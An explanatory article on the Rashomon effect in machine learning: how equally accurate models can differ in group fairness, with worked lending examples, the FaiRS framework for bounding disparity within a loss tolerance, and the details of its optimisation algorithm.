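# The Rashomon set and fairness: how far equally accurate models can differ, and what that means for fairness audits

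## How can equally accurate models differ in fairness?

The Rashomon effect occurs when many models are about equally accurate on the same prediction task but differ in other ways, which can include how they treat demographic groups. For example, two credit-scoring models can make the same number of mistakes on the same applicants, yet one approves men far more often than women while the other approves both at the same rate. An auditor who examines only one model can measure its disparity but cannot tell whether the disparity comes from the prediction task itself or from the choice of model.

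A predictive model is a function f that takes the recorded features of a person, such as income and past defaults, and returns a prediction of an outcome, such as whether they will repay a loan. The prediction may be a yes or no, or a score between 0 and 1. Analysts fit models to past cases and judge them by their loss, the average penalty for the difference between prediction and outcome. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong yes-or-no prediction and 0 for a right one, the loss is the error rate. Analysts choose a model class F, which is a limited set of functions, and look for a member with low loss. For instance, F might be all logistic regressions (weighted sums of the features, turned into probabilities) on a given list of features. A protected group is a set of people who share an attribute, such as race, sex or religion, on which the law restricts discrimination.

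### From the film to a formal set

The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses tell very different stories about the same violent incident. In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) used it for a problem he kept meeting in data, that very different models can have almost the same error. Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best linear regression that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 possible subsets, and generally many of them have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three possible equations. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, so each equation gives a different account of which variables matter, and accuracy gives no good reason to prefer any of the three. He found the same problem with decision trees, where removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different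 tree with almost the same error on test data.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the effect into a set that one can study. They start from a reference model, perhaps a flowchart that an emergency room already uses to predict how severe an injury is, and collect every model in the class whose expected loss exceeds the reference model's by no more than a fixed amount. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, whose FaiRS framework searches such a set for its smallest and largest disparities, write the condition as a ceiling on the loss itself:

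Rashomon set = {f in F : loss(f) ≤ ε}

Studies often set the ceiling on loss at ε = (1 + δ) × loss(benchmark), where the benchmark is a model already in use and δ is a relative tolerance. Other studies add an absolute tolerance to the loss of the best model in the class. The two conventions can produce quite different Rashomon sets. For a benchmark that makes 10 errors on 100 people, an absolute tolerance of one percentage point admits models with up to 11 errors. A relative tolerance of 1% puts the ceiling at 10.1 errors, so it admits no model that makes more errors than the benchmark.

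### Measures of disparity between two groups

Let G be a person's group, A or B, and let Y be 1 if the person would repay and 0 if not. E stands for an average, and the vertical bar means "among people with".

Statistical parity requires the average prediction to be the same in both groups: E[f(X) | G = A] = E[f(X) | G = B]. For yes-or-no decisions, this means equal selection rates. The strict version requires the whole distribution of predictions to be the same, and equal averages are a common relaxation. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, give two objections to parity, both from earlier work. First, a lender can satisfy parity by accepting qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as the percentages match. Second, if the groups repay at different rates, a perfect predictor violates parity.

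Their alternative, equal opportunity, applies only to people with the good outcome. Those who would pay back a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group: Pr(accept | G = A, Y = 1) = Pr(accept | G = B, Y = 1). Each probability is that group's true positive rate.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) stated the corresponding conditions for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Balance for the positive class requires E[f(X) | G = A, Y = 1] = E[f(X) | G = B, Y = 1], and balance for the negative class requires the same equality among people with Y = 0. When predictions are only yes or no, balance for the positive class is equal opportunity, and balance for the negative class means equal false positive rates. The false positive rate is the share of non-repayers whom the model accepts.

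A score is calibrated in a group if, for example, about 70% of the group's members who score 0.7 turn out positive. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can be calibrated in each group and meet both balance conditions only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have the same base rate (share of positive outcomes). So "the fairest model in the Rashomon set" is undefined until someone specifies a fairness measure.

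### Two lending models with ten errors each

Suppose two models each decide which of 100 loan applicants to accept. Groups A and B each have 25 good applicants, who would repay, and 25 bad applicants, who would not.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in group A | 25 good, 5 bad | 20 good, 5 bad |
| Accepted in group B | 20 good, 0 bad | 25 good, 0 bad |
| Errors in A + errors in B | 5 + 5 = 10 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
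| Selection rates, A and B | 60% and 40% | 50% and 50% |
| Selection gap, A minus B | +20 points | 0 points |
| True positive rates, A and B | 100% and 80% | 80% and 100% |
| True positive gap, A minus B | +20 points | −20 points |
| False positive rates, A and B | 20% and 0% | 20% and 0% |
| False positive gap, A minus B | +20 points | +20 points |

Both models are right about 90 people in 100, but only Model 2 satisfies statistical parity. They violate equal opportunity by the same amount, though the group whose applicants would repay but are more often refused differs between them. Their false positive gaps are the same. Because half of each group would repay, a group's selection rate is the average of its true positive and false positive rates, and the selection gap is the average of the gaps in those two rates. For Model 2 these gaps are −20 and +20 percentage points, which cancel. Model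 2 achieves parity in the way Hardt and colleagues warned about, by refusing five people in group A who would repay and accepting five who would not.

How far could the selection gap move if any decision rule at all were allowed, provided it made no more than 10 errors? A perfect rule accepts the 25 good applicants in each group and has a gap of zero. From there, each wrong acceptance raises one group's selection rate by 1/50, or 2 points, and each wrong refusal lowers it by 2 points. In points, therefore:

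selection gap = 2 × (wrong acceptances in A − wrong refusals in A − wrong acceptances in B + wrong refusals in B)

With at most 10 errors in all, the gap must lie between −20 and +20, and it can take any even value in that range, including both ends. Accepting ten bad applicants in A and making no other mistake gives +20, and doing the same in B gives −20. Model 1 already has the maximum gap of +20.

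The true positive gap has a wider range because only 25 people in each group count towards it. One wrong refusal moves it by 4 points, and 10 errors can put it anywhere from −40 to +40. Group size matters for the same reason. In a group of 10 applicants, a single error would shift the selection rate by 10 points while adding no more to the overall loss than any other error. Unequal base rates shift the whole range. With 30 good applicants in A and 20 in B, the perfect rule has a selection rate gap of 20 points, and rules with up to 10 errors have gaps from 0 to +40.

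Accuracy limits how far the models can differ. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) proved in *Model Multiplicity* that two models with error rate p disagree on at most a share 2p of cases, because wherever two yes-or-no predictions differ, one of them must be wrong. In the example, that limit is 20 applicants, and the rules at the two ends of the range disagree on all 20. Disparity can therefore vary most on tasks that are hard to predict. With two groups of equal size and equal base rates, the selection gap could reach only 2 percentage points in either direction at a 1% error rate, but 60 points at a 30% error rate.

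A real model class will reach only part of the interval. The calculation assumed a rule that could choose exactly which applicants to misjudge, but a model can use only their features. Kleinberg and colleagues describe people with identical features as indistinguishable to the procedure. Suppose the five good applicants whom Model 1 refuses in group B have the same recorded income and credit history as five whom it accepts in group A. Then no model that leaves group membership out of its inputs could make Model 1's decisions. The form of the model narrows the interval further. A logistic regression with one cutoff accepts everyone on one side of a straight boundary and cannot also accept scattered individuals on the other. How much of the interval is reachable depends on the data and on F.

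Models with nearly equal accuracy can differ in fairness in practice. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) trained possible replacements for RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. They included CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, and SLIM, a scoring system with whole-number points. On 1,881 people released in 2019, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy among reoffenders and among everyone else) was 70.7% for CatBoost and 70.0% for SLIM. The largest difference in false positive rates between any two demographic groups was 11.4 points for CatBoost and 2.5 for SLIM, while their false negative gaps were nearly the same. On the training data, however, the false positive gap was 17.8 points for CatBoost and 30.1 for SLIM, so choosing the model with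 the smaller gap in training would have meant choosing the one with the larger gap on later releases.

### Where the multiplicity comes from

Black and colleagues give the most general account. Once the developer has fixed what to predict, each later decision may lead to a different model of similar accuracy. These decisions include which features to use, which cases to train on, which model class to adopt, and which random numbers to start from. To explain why the resulting models can differ, Black and colleagues split a model's error into noise, bias, and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make. Bias is the distance between that predictor and the typical model produced by a training process, and variance is the scatter of individual models around the typical one. They prove that, among models with equal error, the expected disagreement between two randomly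 drawn models lies between half the variance and twice the variance. A more flexible model class can therefore lower error by reducing bias and still increase disagreement. Models must converge as their error approaches that of the best possible predictor, at least where outcomes are more predictable than a coin toss, but Black and colleagues argue that models in practice remain well short of that point.

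Noise may also help explain why there are often so many good models. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out that outcomes in people's lives depend on events that no dataset contains. Whether someone commits a crime within two years of leaving prison, for example, may depend on whether they find a job. Noisy outcomes make the measured loss more variable, so models that fit the training data do worse on new data. Analysts notice this and switch to a simpler model class, where a larger fraction of all the models comes close to the best one. The researchers checked this last step on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. They also found that, even without the switch, predictions within the Rashomon set tend to become more diverse as noise increases. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024)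 presents this argument as one theory of why the Rashomon effect is so common, which seems appropriately cautious. The theory concerns how many good models there are and how much their predictions vary, neither of which determines the gap between groups.

Some apparent noise is missing information. Applicants who look identical on a credit file may differ in ways nobody recorded, and a model fitted to that file has to treat them alike. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, distinguishes the information lost when analysts reduce the world to variables and probabilities from the information lost because they have only a finite sample. Better data can reduce the loss from sampling.

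Even a large sample contains only one outcome per person. A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying enters the data as either "repaid" or "defaulted". If chance had gone the other way, the same procedure would have produced a different, equally justified model. In *Observational Multiplicity*, George, Needell and Ustun (2025) estimate this effect by fitting a model, drawing new outcomes from its predicted probabilities, refitting many times and recording how much each person's prediction varies. Predictions tend to vary more for people whose chances are close to even and for people with few similar cases in the data, and they often vary more in some groups than in others. The refitted models need not all belong to one Rashomon set, because the usual definition holds the dataset fixed. George and colleagues regard that as a shortcoming.

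Developers also introduce randomness when they train a model. Training a neural network usually begins from random weights and presents the data in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Breiman trained a small network 100 times from different starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Strobel and colleagues (2023) found that fairness measures also vary strongly from one training run to the next, mainly because of the order of the data, and traced the variation to unstable learning on under-represented groups. Changing the order for a single pass through the data could shift accuracy between groups, with negligible effect on overall performance. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, six runs differed only in their seed. Across those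 runs, results for Black speakers, the worst-served group, spanned a range 2.7 times as wide as the uncertainty interval calculated from a single run.

The most important source of randomness seems to depend on what is measured. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks while varying one source at a time. Random starting weights often produced fewer near-optimal models than random data order did, yet those models disagreed more in their predictions, so the number of good models is a poor guide to how differently they behave. The experiments used standard benchmarks, such as images of clothing, and did not measure group disparities, so they do not contradict the finding about data order.

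Developers make the remaining choices themselves, but not always deliberately. Ganesh and colleagues, in the 2025 review, distinguish intentional choices, such as adding a penalty for disparity during training, from conventional ones, such as adopting a popular architecture out of habit, and arbitrary ones, such as the random seed. Only intentional choices steer a model towards a known property. The effect of an arbitrary choice on fairness usually becomes visible only after training, and only if somebody measures it. Black and colleagues warn that a developer who compares the candidates on accuracy alone may end up with one of the least fair models in the set without gaining anything in return.

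## What does the FaiRS framework calculate?

FaiRS calculates the minimum and maximum disparity between two groups among models in a class F whose loss is at most ε. It also finds the model in this set whose disparity is closest to zero. The user supplies the model class F, the loss bound ε and the measure of disparity.

### The two optimisation problems

Coston and colleagues write the first problem as:

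minimise disparity(f) over all f in F, subject to loss(f) ≤ ε

The answer is the lower end of the disparity range, and maximising disparity(f) under the same bound gives the upper end. Disparity has a sign here. A positive value means that group A receives higher predictions on average, and a negative value means that group B does. The second problem ignores the sign:

minimise |disparity(f)| over all f in F, subject to loss(f) ≤ ε

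FaiRS finds the fairest replacement for the benchmark, by the chosen measure. Suppose a class contains only six models, one of which is the benchmark.

| Model | Loss | Selection gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.200 | +12 points |
| P | 0.199 | +9 points |
| Q | 0.202 | +3 points |
| R | 0.201 | +15 points |
| S | 0.202 | −7 points |
| T | 0.206 | +1 point |

If ε is 0.202, every model except T belongs to the Rashomon set, and the disparity range runs from −7 points (S) to +15 (R). S is the minimum only because its disparity is negative, meaning that it favours group B. The solution to the second problem is Q, which has a gap of 3 points. FaiRS also permits randomised models, which choose one of several models at random for each prediction. Choosing Q 70% of the time and S 30% of the time would give an expected gap of zero, and the loss would still be 0.202.

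The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) separates methods that list or sample the models in a Rashomon set from methods that compute only its extremes. FaiRS finds only the extremes, which takes less computation but doesn't show how the models are distributed between them. A range of −7 to +15 points could come from a set in which nearly every model has a gap of about 12 points, or from one in which small gaps are common.

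### One formula for several kinds of disparity

Coston and colleagues measure disparity with a weighted sum of two average predictions:

disparity(f) = β₀ E[f(X) | E₀] + β₁ E[f(X) | E₁]

E without a subscript is still the average. E₀ and E₁ are conditions that pick out the people to average over, and β₀ and β₁ are weights. With group A in the second term and group B in the first, the choices are:

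| Objective | E₀ | E₁ | β₀ | β₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | G = B | G = A | −1 | 1 |
| Balance for the positive class | G = B, Y = 1 | G = A, Y = 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Balance for the negative class | G = B, Y = 0 | G = A, Y = 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Affirmative action | none | G = A | 0 | 1 |
| Qualified affirmative action | none | G = A, Y = 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last two objectives do not compare groups. Coston and colleagues define them for a risk score, where a low value helps the person, so a decision maker would minimise the average score of a historically disadvantaged group. A lender using a repayment score would maximise the average instead. The "qualified" version averages over only the members of that group with the outcome Y = 1, which in the lending example means those who would repay.

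The weights can be any numbers, so the formula can also express some rules about ratios. Under the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group rate. If group A has the higher rate, setting β₀ = 1 and β₁ = −0.8 gives B's rate minus 0.8 times A's rate. The model complies exactly when this result is zero or more. If A's rate is 60% and B's is 40%, the result is 0.40 − 0.48 = −0.08, so the model violates the rule. Calibration does not fit the formula, because it concerns people with a given prediction, and E₀ and E₁ can depend only on group and outcome.

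Equal average scores are a weak form of parity when a lender later applies a cutoff. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.5, while half of group B scores 0.2 and the other half 0.8. Both groups average 0.5, but with a cutoff of 0.6 the lender accepts nobody in A and half of B. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019), whose method FaiRS adapts, avoids this by requiring similar acceptance rates at every possible cutoff.

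Agarwal and colleagues also study bounded group loss, which requires the average loss in each group to stay below a set level. It suits a service such as face recognition, where the concern is that the system works badly for some people. Coston and colleagues adapt the idea by measuring disparity as the difference between the two groups' losses. This changes its meaning somewhat, because a model can reduce the difference by performing worse for the better-off group, which Agarwal and colleagues' version never requires. The choice of measure can also reverse which of two models ranks as fairer. The two lending models with ten errors each are an example. The one with a 20-point selection gap makes five errors in each group, so its loss difference is zero. The one with equal selection rates has a larger loss difference because all ten of its errors are in group A.

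### Setting the loss bound from a benchmark

Coston and colleagues set the bound with a relative tolerance, ε = (1 + δ) × loss(benchmark), so a benchmark loss of 0.200 and a δ of 1% give ε = 0.202. If loss is the error rate, a replacement model may make up to 202 errors per 1,000 people where the benchmark makes 200. There is no lower limit on loss, so models much more accurate than the benchmark also belong to the set.

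Absolute tolerances are often looser. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) describes a 1–3% drop in accuracy from the best model as typical. For a model with a 20% error rate, a drop of one percentage point already corresponds to δ = 5%.

The benchmark does not have to be the best model, or even belong to F. If it is a poor model, the set can contain better ones even when δ = 0. Among the six models, for example, P is both more accurate and fairer than the benchmark. If F is too limited to contain a model that meets the bound, the set is empty.

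FaiRS needs only the benchmark's average loss to set the bound. Post-processing methods, which adjust an existing model's outputs to make them fairer, typically need the model's prediction for each person. This difference helps an outside auditor when a vendor will disclose summary statistics but not the model. The loss figure must come from a comparable population and use the same loss function. The auditor also needs the benchmark's average prediction in each group to calculate its disparity and place it within the range.

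A larger tolerance δ brings in many more models and can only widen the range, since every model that met the old bound still meets the new one. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, counted every possible set of yes-or-no predictions for the 1,000 people in a German credit dataset. Raising the tolerance from 0.5 to 2 percentage points of accuracy increased the number of near-optimal sets from about 5 × 10⁶⁵ to 6 × 10¹¹⁹. They advise companies to choose the largest tolerance their business can accept, and to expect the search to use all of it. In their experiments, the optimised models did so until the disparity disappeared. Randomly sampled linear models used on average only 40%, 15% and 2% of the tolerance on three datasets, so the warning applies mainly to flexible model classes and deliberate optimisation.

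### The contrast with fairness-constrained training

Most methods for fair learning fix the fairness requirement and look for the most accurate model that meets it. For statistical parity, Agarwal and colleagues solve:

minimise loss(f) over all f in F, subject to |Pr(f(X) ≥ z | G = a) − Pr(f(X) ≥ z)| ≤ εₐ for every group a and cutoff z

Here εₐ limits unfairness, whereas ε in FaiRS limits loss. With a simple limit on the size of the selection gap, this approach picks P from the six models if the limit is 10 points, Q if it is 5, and T if it is 2. T's loss is 3% above the benchmark's. FaiRS also picks Q at δ = 1%, and T at δ = 3% if randomised models are left out.

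The two approaches can therefore lead to the same models, and a user who tried every possible limit would see much the same trade-off either way. Agarwal and colleagues note that, for bounded group loss, minimising overall loss while limiting each group's loss is equivalent to minimising the worst group's loss while keeping overall loss low. In practice, the approaches differ in which quantity the user must choose beforehand. FaiRS also computes the upper end of the range, which fairness-constrained training is not designed to find. Such training would never return R, because P is both fairer and more accurate, but an auditor needs R to know how much worse the benchmark could have been.

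### Is a tolerable loss easier to state than a tolerable disparity?

Coston and colleagues argue that a lender may not know what difference in credit scores between groups is acceptable, but can easily name an acceptable default rate among approved loans. Their own constraint limits average loss over all applicants, which is not quite the same thing. In the earlier example of 100 applicants, 50 of whom would repay, a lender who makes ten errors could refuse ten applicants who would repay and have no defaults, or accept ten who would not and have ten defaults among 60 loans, about 17%.

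Other formulations are closer to what lenders care about. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) lets the user set separate limits on false negative and false positive rates. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires an alternative to be at least as accurate as the original for both groups. A model that moved five errors from group B to group A would meet FaiRS's single bound but fail this requirement.

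Evidence from US lenders also suggests that it is hard to agree on how much loss in performance is tolerable. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Some firms built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest within 1–2% of the best performance. But firms nearly always set these thresholds ad hoc, and one interviewee said that the staff responsible for model performance and those responsible for fair lending had to "hash it out". Some modellers accepted no loss at all. If the baseline scored 0.50 on a measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers, they rejected alternatives that scored 0.49. Some firms measured performance by accuracy, while others forecast the dollars lost.

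Under an agreement with two advocacy groups, the law firm Relman Colfax spent three years as independent monitor of the lending platform Upstart's model. Its report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), says that Upstart adopted nearly all of its recommendations, but the two never agreed on how much worse a fairer model could perform. Relman Colfax wanted to accept alternatives whose performance fell within the baseline's range of uncertainty. Upstart replied that its business depended on the most accurate predictions possible, because its investors were highly sensitive to accuracy. Relman Colfax warned that lenders who insist on exactly equal performance may rarely or never adopt fairer models. US law doesn't set a number either. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) shows that US agencies have sometimes asked for alternatives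 that are "equally effective" and sometimes for ones that are only "approximately" so.

Choosing δ is also a value judgement. Among the six models, a lender who uses a single model ends up with a gap of 3 points if δ is 1%, and 1 point if δ is 3%. Either way, the lender has accepted a disparity, perhaps without knowing its size in advance. Because the ceiling on loss is hard, FaiRS allows any increase below it for even a tiny gain in fairness, but no increase above it for even a large gain. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) treats how much accuracy to give up for less disparity as an open question, including whether the rate should be constant, such as two points less disparity for each point of accuracy lost.

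A lender can at least base δ on the loss of accuracy it already tolerates. Models become less accurate as conditions change, and lenders often accept some decline before they retrain. One person interviewed by Black, Bogen and colleagues asked why a firm that accepts a 2.5% or 5% decline from changing conditions could not accept the same decline to reduce disparity. Relman Colfax describes using the same threshold, for example 5%, for both purposes. The comparison is a good argument against a lender who calls a small loss intolerable, but it does not establish how much accuracy a lender should give up.

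Disparity has its own reference points, such as the four-fifths rule, or the stricter 90% ratio that Upstart adopted at the monitor's suggestion. Upstart uses that ratio to decide when to search for alternatives, so it does not define an acceptable disparity. Several interviewees wanted a regulator to give them a number for tolerable loss, which suggests that in US lending a tolerable loss is no easier to state than a tolerable disparity. A better reason to fix the loss is that auditors ask whether a model could have performed as well with less disparity. Reporting the range for several values of δ shows readers how the choice of δ affects it. Coston and colleagues reported ranges at 1%, 5% and 10% for COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending. They did not have the data behind the score, so they computed the ranges on half of a dataset of defendants that the news organisation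 ProPublica had compiled.

### What auditors and developers do with the result

An auditor uses the first problem to see where the deployed model lies in the range. The benchmark in the example has a gap of +12 points in a range from −7 to +15, so its gap is close to the largest possible at its level of performance. That would weaken a claim that the disparity was a business necessity. If the benchmark were instead near +3 in a range from +2 to +15, switching to another model in the class could reduce the gap only slightly at that tolerance, and could not remove it. A benchmark from outside F can lie beyond either end of the range. The same reasoning applies outside lending, and Coston and colleagues suggest that employment regulators could examine software that screens job applications.

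A developer uses the second problem to find a replacement. The developer needs a model that the organisation can run, whereas an auditor can work with any class of models that shows what was achievable. The replacement may also have to meet conditions that neither problem contains, since each considers only one measure of disparity between two groups. Relman Colfax would not recommend an alternative model to Upstart if it failed reasonable validation checks, created significant new disparities for another protected group, or helped one group but predicted risk meaningfully less accurately for another. If group A were men and group B women, model Q could reduce the gap between them and still widen a gap by race or age, so the developer would have to measure those gaps separately before adopting it.

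## How does the algorithm find the ends of the range?

FaiRS finds each end of the range by solving a long series of ordinary classification problems. The example with six models computed the loss and disparity of each one, but this is impossible for a class with infinitely many members, such as all logistic regressions on a given list of features. Computer scientists call the kind of method FaiRS uses a reduction, which *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization* (2019) defines as using the solutions to one machine learning problem to solve another. The main advantage of a reduction is that the same procedure works for any model class with a training algorithm that can give some examples more weight than others.

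### Randomised models

Coston and colleagues first enlarge the set of candidates to include randomised models. If such a model, Q, uses each model f in F with probability Q(f), its loss and disparity are weighted averages:

loss(Q) = Σ Q(f) × loss(f)

disparity(Q) = Σ Q(f) × disparity(f)

The optimisation problem stays the same, except that the search now covers all such mixtures.

Suppose model J has a loss of 0.100 and a disparity of 0.12, model K has a loss of 0.104 and a disparity of 0.02, and the bound ε is 0.101. K breaks the bound, so J is the only single model in the Rashomon set. But a rule that uses J three times in four and K once in four has:

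loss = 0.75 × 0.100 + 0.25 × 0.104 = 0.101

disparity = 0.75 × 0.12 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.095

The mixture meets the bound and has about a fifth less disparity than J.

### Turning scores into yes-or-no answers

The next step comes from *Fair Regression*, by Agarwal and colleagues. For any cutoff z, a score f(x) becomes a yes-or-no answer, h(x, z), which is 1 if f(x) ≥ z and 0 otherwise. The method uses N evenly spaced cutoffs from 1/N to 1. With 40 cutoffs, a score of 0.63 passes the 25 cutoffs from 0.025 to 0.625. The share it passes, 25/40 = 0.625, is the score rounded down to the nearest cutoff. The method therefore uses the average of the 40 answers in place of the score, and the difference between the groups' average answers in place of the disparity. Coston and colleagues prove that this changes the disparity by at most (|β₀| + |β₁|)/N, where β₀ and β₁ are the weights in the disparity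 formula. For a comparison of two groups with 40 cutoffs, the limit is 0.05. The actual change is usually much smaller, because rounding lowers both groups' averages.

The loss needs a similar translation. For a person with outcome y, a "yes" at cutoff z has the cost:

c(y, z) = N × [loss of predicting z + 1/(2N) − loss of predicting z − 1/(2N)]

This is the rate at which the person's loss changes as their score rises past z. If the loss is half the squared error, (y − f)²/2, then c(y, z) = z − y. A "yes" at the cutoff 0.3 has a cost of −0.7 for a borrower who repaid (y = 1), meaning it reduces the loss, and a cost of 0.3 for one who defaulted (y = 0). Averaged over all people and cutoffs, these costs equal the model's loss minus a constant c₀, apart from rounding. The requirement loss ≤ ε therefore becomes average cost ≤ ε̂, where ε̂ is ε − c₀ plus a small allowance for sampling error.

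### A game over models and prices

Coston and colleagues combine the objective and the constraint in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(Q, λ) = disparity(Q) + λ × (cost(Q) − ε̂), with λ between 0 and a limit λmax

The multiplier λ is the penalty, in units of disparity, for each unit of loss above the bound. The method treats L as the payoff in a game where one player chooses models to make L small and the other chooses λ to make it large. The second player gains by raising λ when the models' loss exceeds the bound, and by cutting λ to zero when the loss is below it. At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing their choice, and if λmax is large enough, the first player's mixture of models solves the original problem.

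For the two models above, L is 0.12 − 0.001λ for J and 0.02 + 0.003λ for K, and the two are equal when λ is 25. When λ is below 25, K has the lower L, so the first player chooses it. K breaks the bound, which gives the second player a reason to raise λ. When λ is above 25, the first player chooses J, which gives the second player a reason to lower λ. Neither model is stable on its own, so the equilibrium has to be a mixture. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) shows that games of this kind can lack an equilibrium in single models when the problem is not convex, as with neural networks, but that under general conditions they have one in mixtures.

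The algorithm approaches the equilibrium in rounds. It keeps a running total θ, which starts at zero, and in each round it takes these steps:

1. Set λ = λmax × e^θ / (1 + e^θ). In the first round this is half of λmax.
2. Find the single model that minimises L at this λ.
3. Form a mixture that gives equal probability to the model from every round so far, and average the values of λ in the same way. Calculate how much each player could gain by switching to the best reply to the other's average.
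4. Stop if neither could gain more than a small number ν. Otherwise add η × (cost of the new model − ε̂) to θ, where η is a step size, and begin the next round.

This way of updating λ is called exponentiated gradient. In the example, θ rises by 0.003η each time the algorithm picks K and falls by 0.001η each time it picks J. If λmax is well above 25, λ therefore settles near 25, and the algorithm picks J three times as often as K. The average over all rounds then approaches the mixture calculated earlier.

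Step 2 is a cost-sensitive classification problem. The training data have one row for each pair of a person and a cutoff. Each row has its own cost for the answer "yes", and the learner searches for the model with the lowest total cost. Suppose the measure is statistical parity, the two groups are of equal size and the loss is half the squared error. The cost is 2 + λ(z − y) for a row from group A and −2 + λ(z − y) for one from group B. The 2 is the weight of 1 in the disparity formula divided by the group's share of the data. For a borrower in group A who repaid, a "yes" at the cutoff 0.3 has a cost of −15.5 when λ is 25, so training favours "yes". When λ is 1, the cost is 1.3, and training favours "no" even though the borrower repaid. Group membership affects only these training costs, so the finished model doesn't need it as an input.

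To find the upper end of the range, the user reverses the signs of β₀ and β₁ and runs the search again.

### What FaiRS takes from fair classification

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) devised this use of the game for yes-or-no classifiers in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. They minimised error subject to limits on unfairness and showed that each cost-sensitive problem is equivalent to weighted classification. The label is "yes" where a "yes" costs less than a "no", and the weight is the size of the difference between the two costs. *Fair Regression* extended the method to scores by adding the grid of cutoffs. In both papers the multipliers adjust the penalty on each group while the part of each cost that depends on the outcome stays fixed, whereas in FaiRS λ adjusts the weight on the outcome and the group part stays fixed.

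FaiRS swaps the objective and the constraint, so it needs only one multiplier. In *Fair Regression*, two groups and 40 cutoffs make 160 constraints, because each parity limit applies in both directions. The proven maximum number of rounds is 16λmax² ln(161)/ν² for that problem and 4λmax² ln(2)/ν² for FaiRS, which is about 29 times smaller if λmax and ν are the same. Part of the reduction comes from FaiRS using a weaker form of parity.

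The swap also means that FaiRS returns no model if the Rashomon set is empty. A parity constraint, by contrast, can always be met if the class contains a model that gives everyone the same score, because that model satisfies parity.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 of Coston and colleagues treats the n people in the data as a random sample from a larger population. With high probability, the search returns a mixture Q̂ that satisfies, in the population:

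loss(Q̂) ≤ ε + Õ(n^−φ)

disparity(Q̂) ≤ disparity(Q) + Õ(n₀^−φ) + Õ(n₁^−φ), for every mixture Q with loss(Q) ≤ ε

If the search returns a mixture, that mixture nearly meets the loss bound, and its disparity is nearly as low as that of any mixture that does meet it. If the search returns nothing, no mixture in the class meets the bound. The search takes at most O(n^4φ) rounds, where O means "up to a constant factor". A tilde over the O means that logarithmic factors are omitted too. n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people who meet conditions E₀ and E₁. For statistical parity, these are the members of groups B and A, respectively.

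The exponent φ depends on how flexible the model class is. Coston and colleagues assume that the class's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well it can fit random coin flips, shrinks at least as fast as n^−φ, where φ is at most 1/2. According to the 2018 paper by Agarwal and colleagues, φ is 1/2 for the vast majority of classifier families. With that value, four times as much data halves the error terms and multiplies the maximum number of rounds by 16. The theorem also requires N and λmax to grow in proportion to n^φ and ν to shrink in proportion to n^−φ. It assumes that step 2 finds the best model exactly.

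Most of the error can come from a small group. If 100 of 10,000 people belong to group B, the error term for B is about ten times the one for A, ignoring constants. Balance for the positive class includes only the members who had the outcome, so the groups are even smaller.

### Reducing the answer to two models

After 500 rounds the mixture may contain 500 models, which makes it slow to run and hard to describe. Coston and colleagues shrink it with a linear program from Cotter and colleagues. It keeps the models h₁ to h_T from the T rounds and chooses new probabilities p₁ to p_T:

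minimise Σ pₜ × disparity(hₜ), subject to Σ pₜ × cost(hₜ) ≤ ε̂ + 2ν

In practice they use the smallest non-negative ν for which some choice of probabilities satisfies the constraint. Cotter and colleagues prove that a problem with m constraints needs a mixture of at most m + 1 models, so two are enough for FaiRS, which has one constraint. A graph with loss on the horizontal axis and disparity on the vertical axis shows why. Each model is a point, and mixtures fill the area enclosed by the lines between the points. The lowest point that meets the loss bound is either a model or a point on a line between two models, as with J and K. On the COMPAS training data, the ranges from two-model mixtures closely tracked those from the full mixtures.

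The search for the fairest replacement, which minimises the absolute disparity, needs one more step. The absolute value of an average is not the average of the absolute values, so Coston and colleagues add a slack variable ξ:

minimise ξ, subject to disparity(Q) ≤ ξ, −disparity(Q) ≤ ξ and loss(Q) ≤ ε

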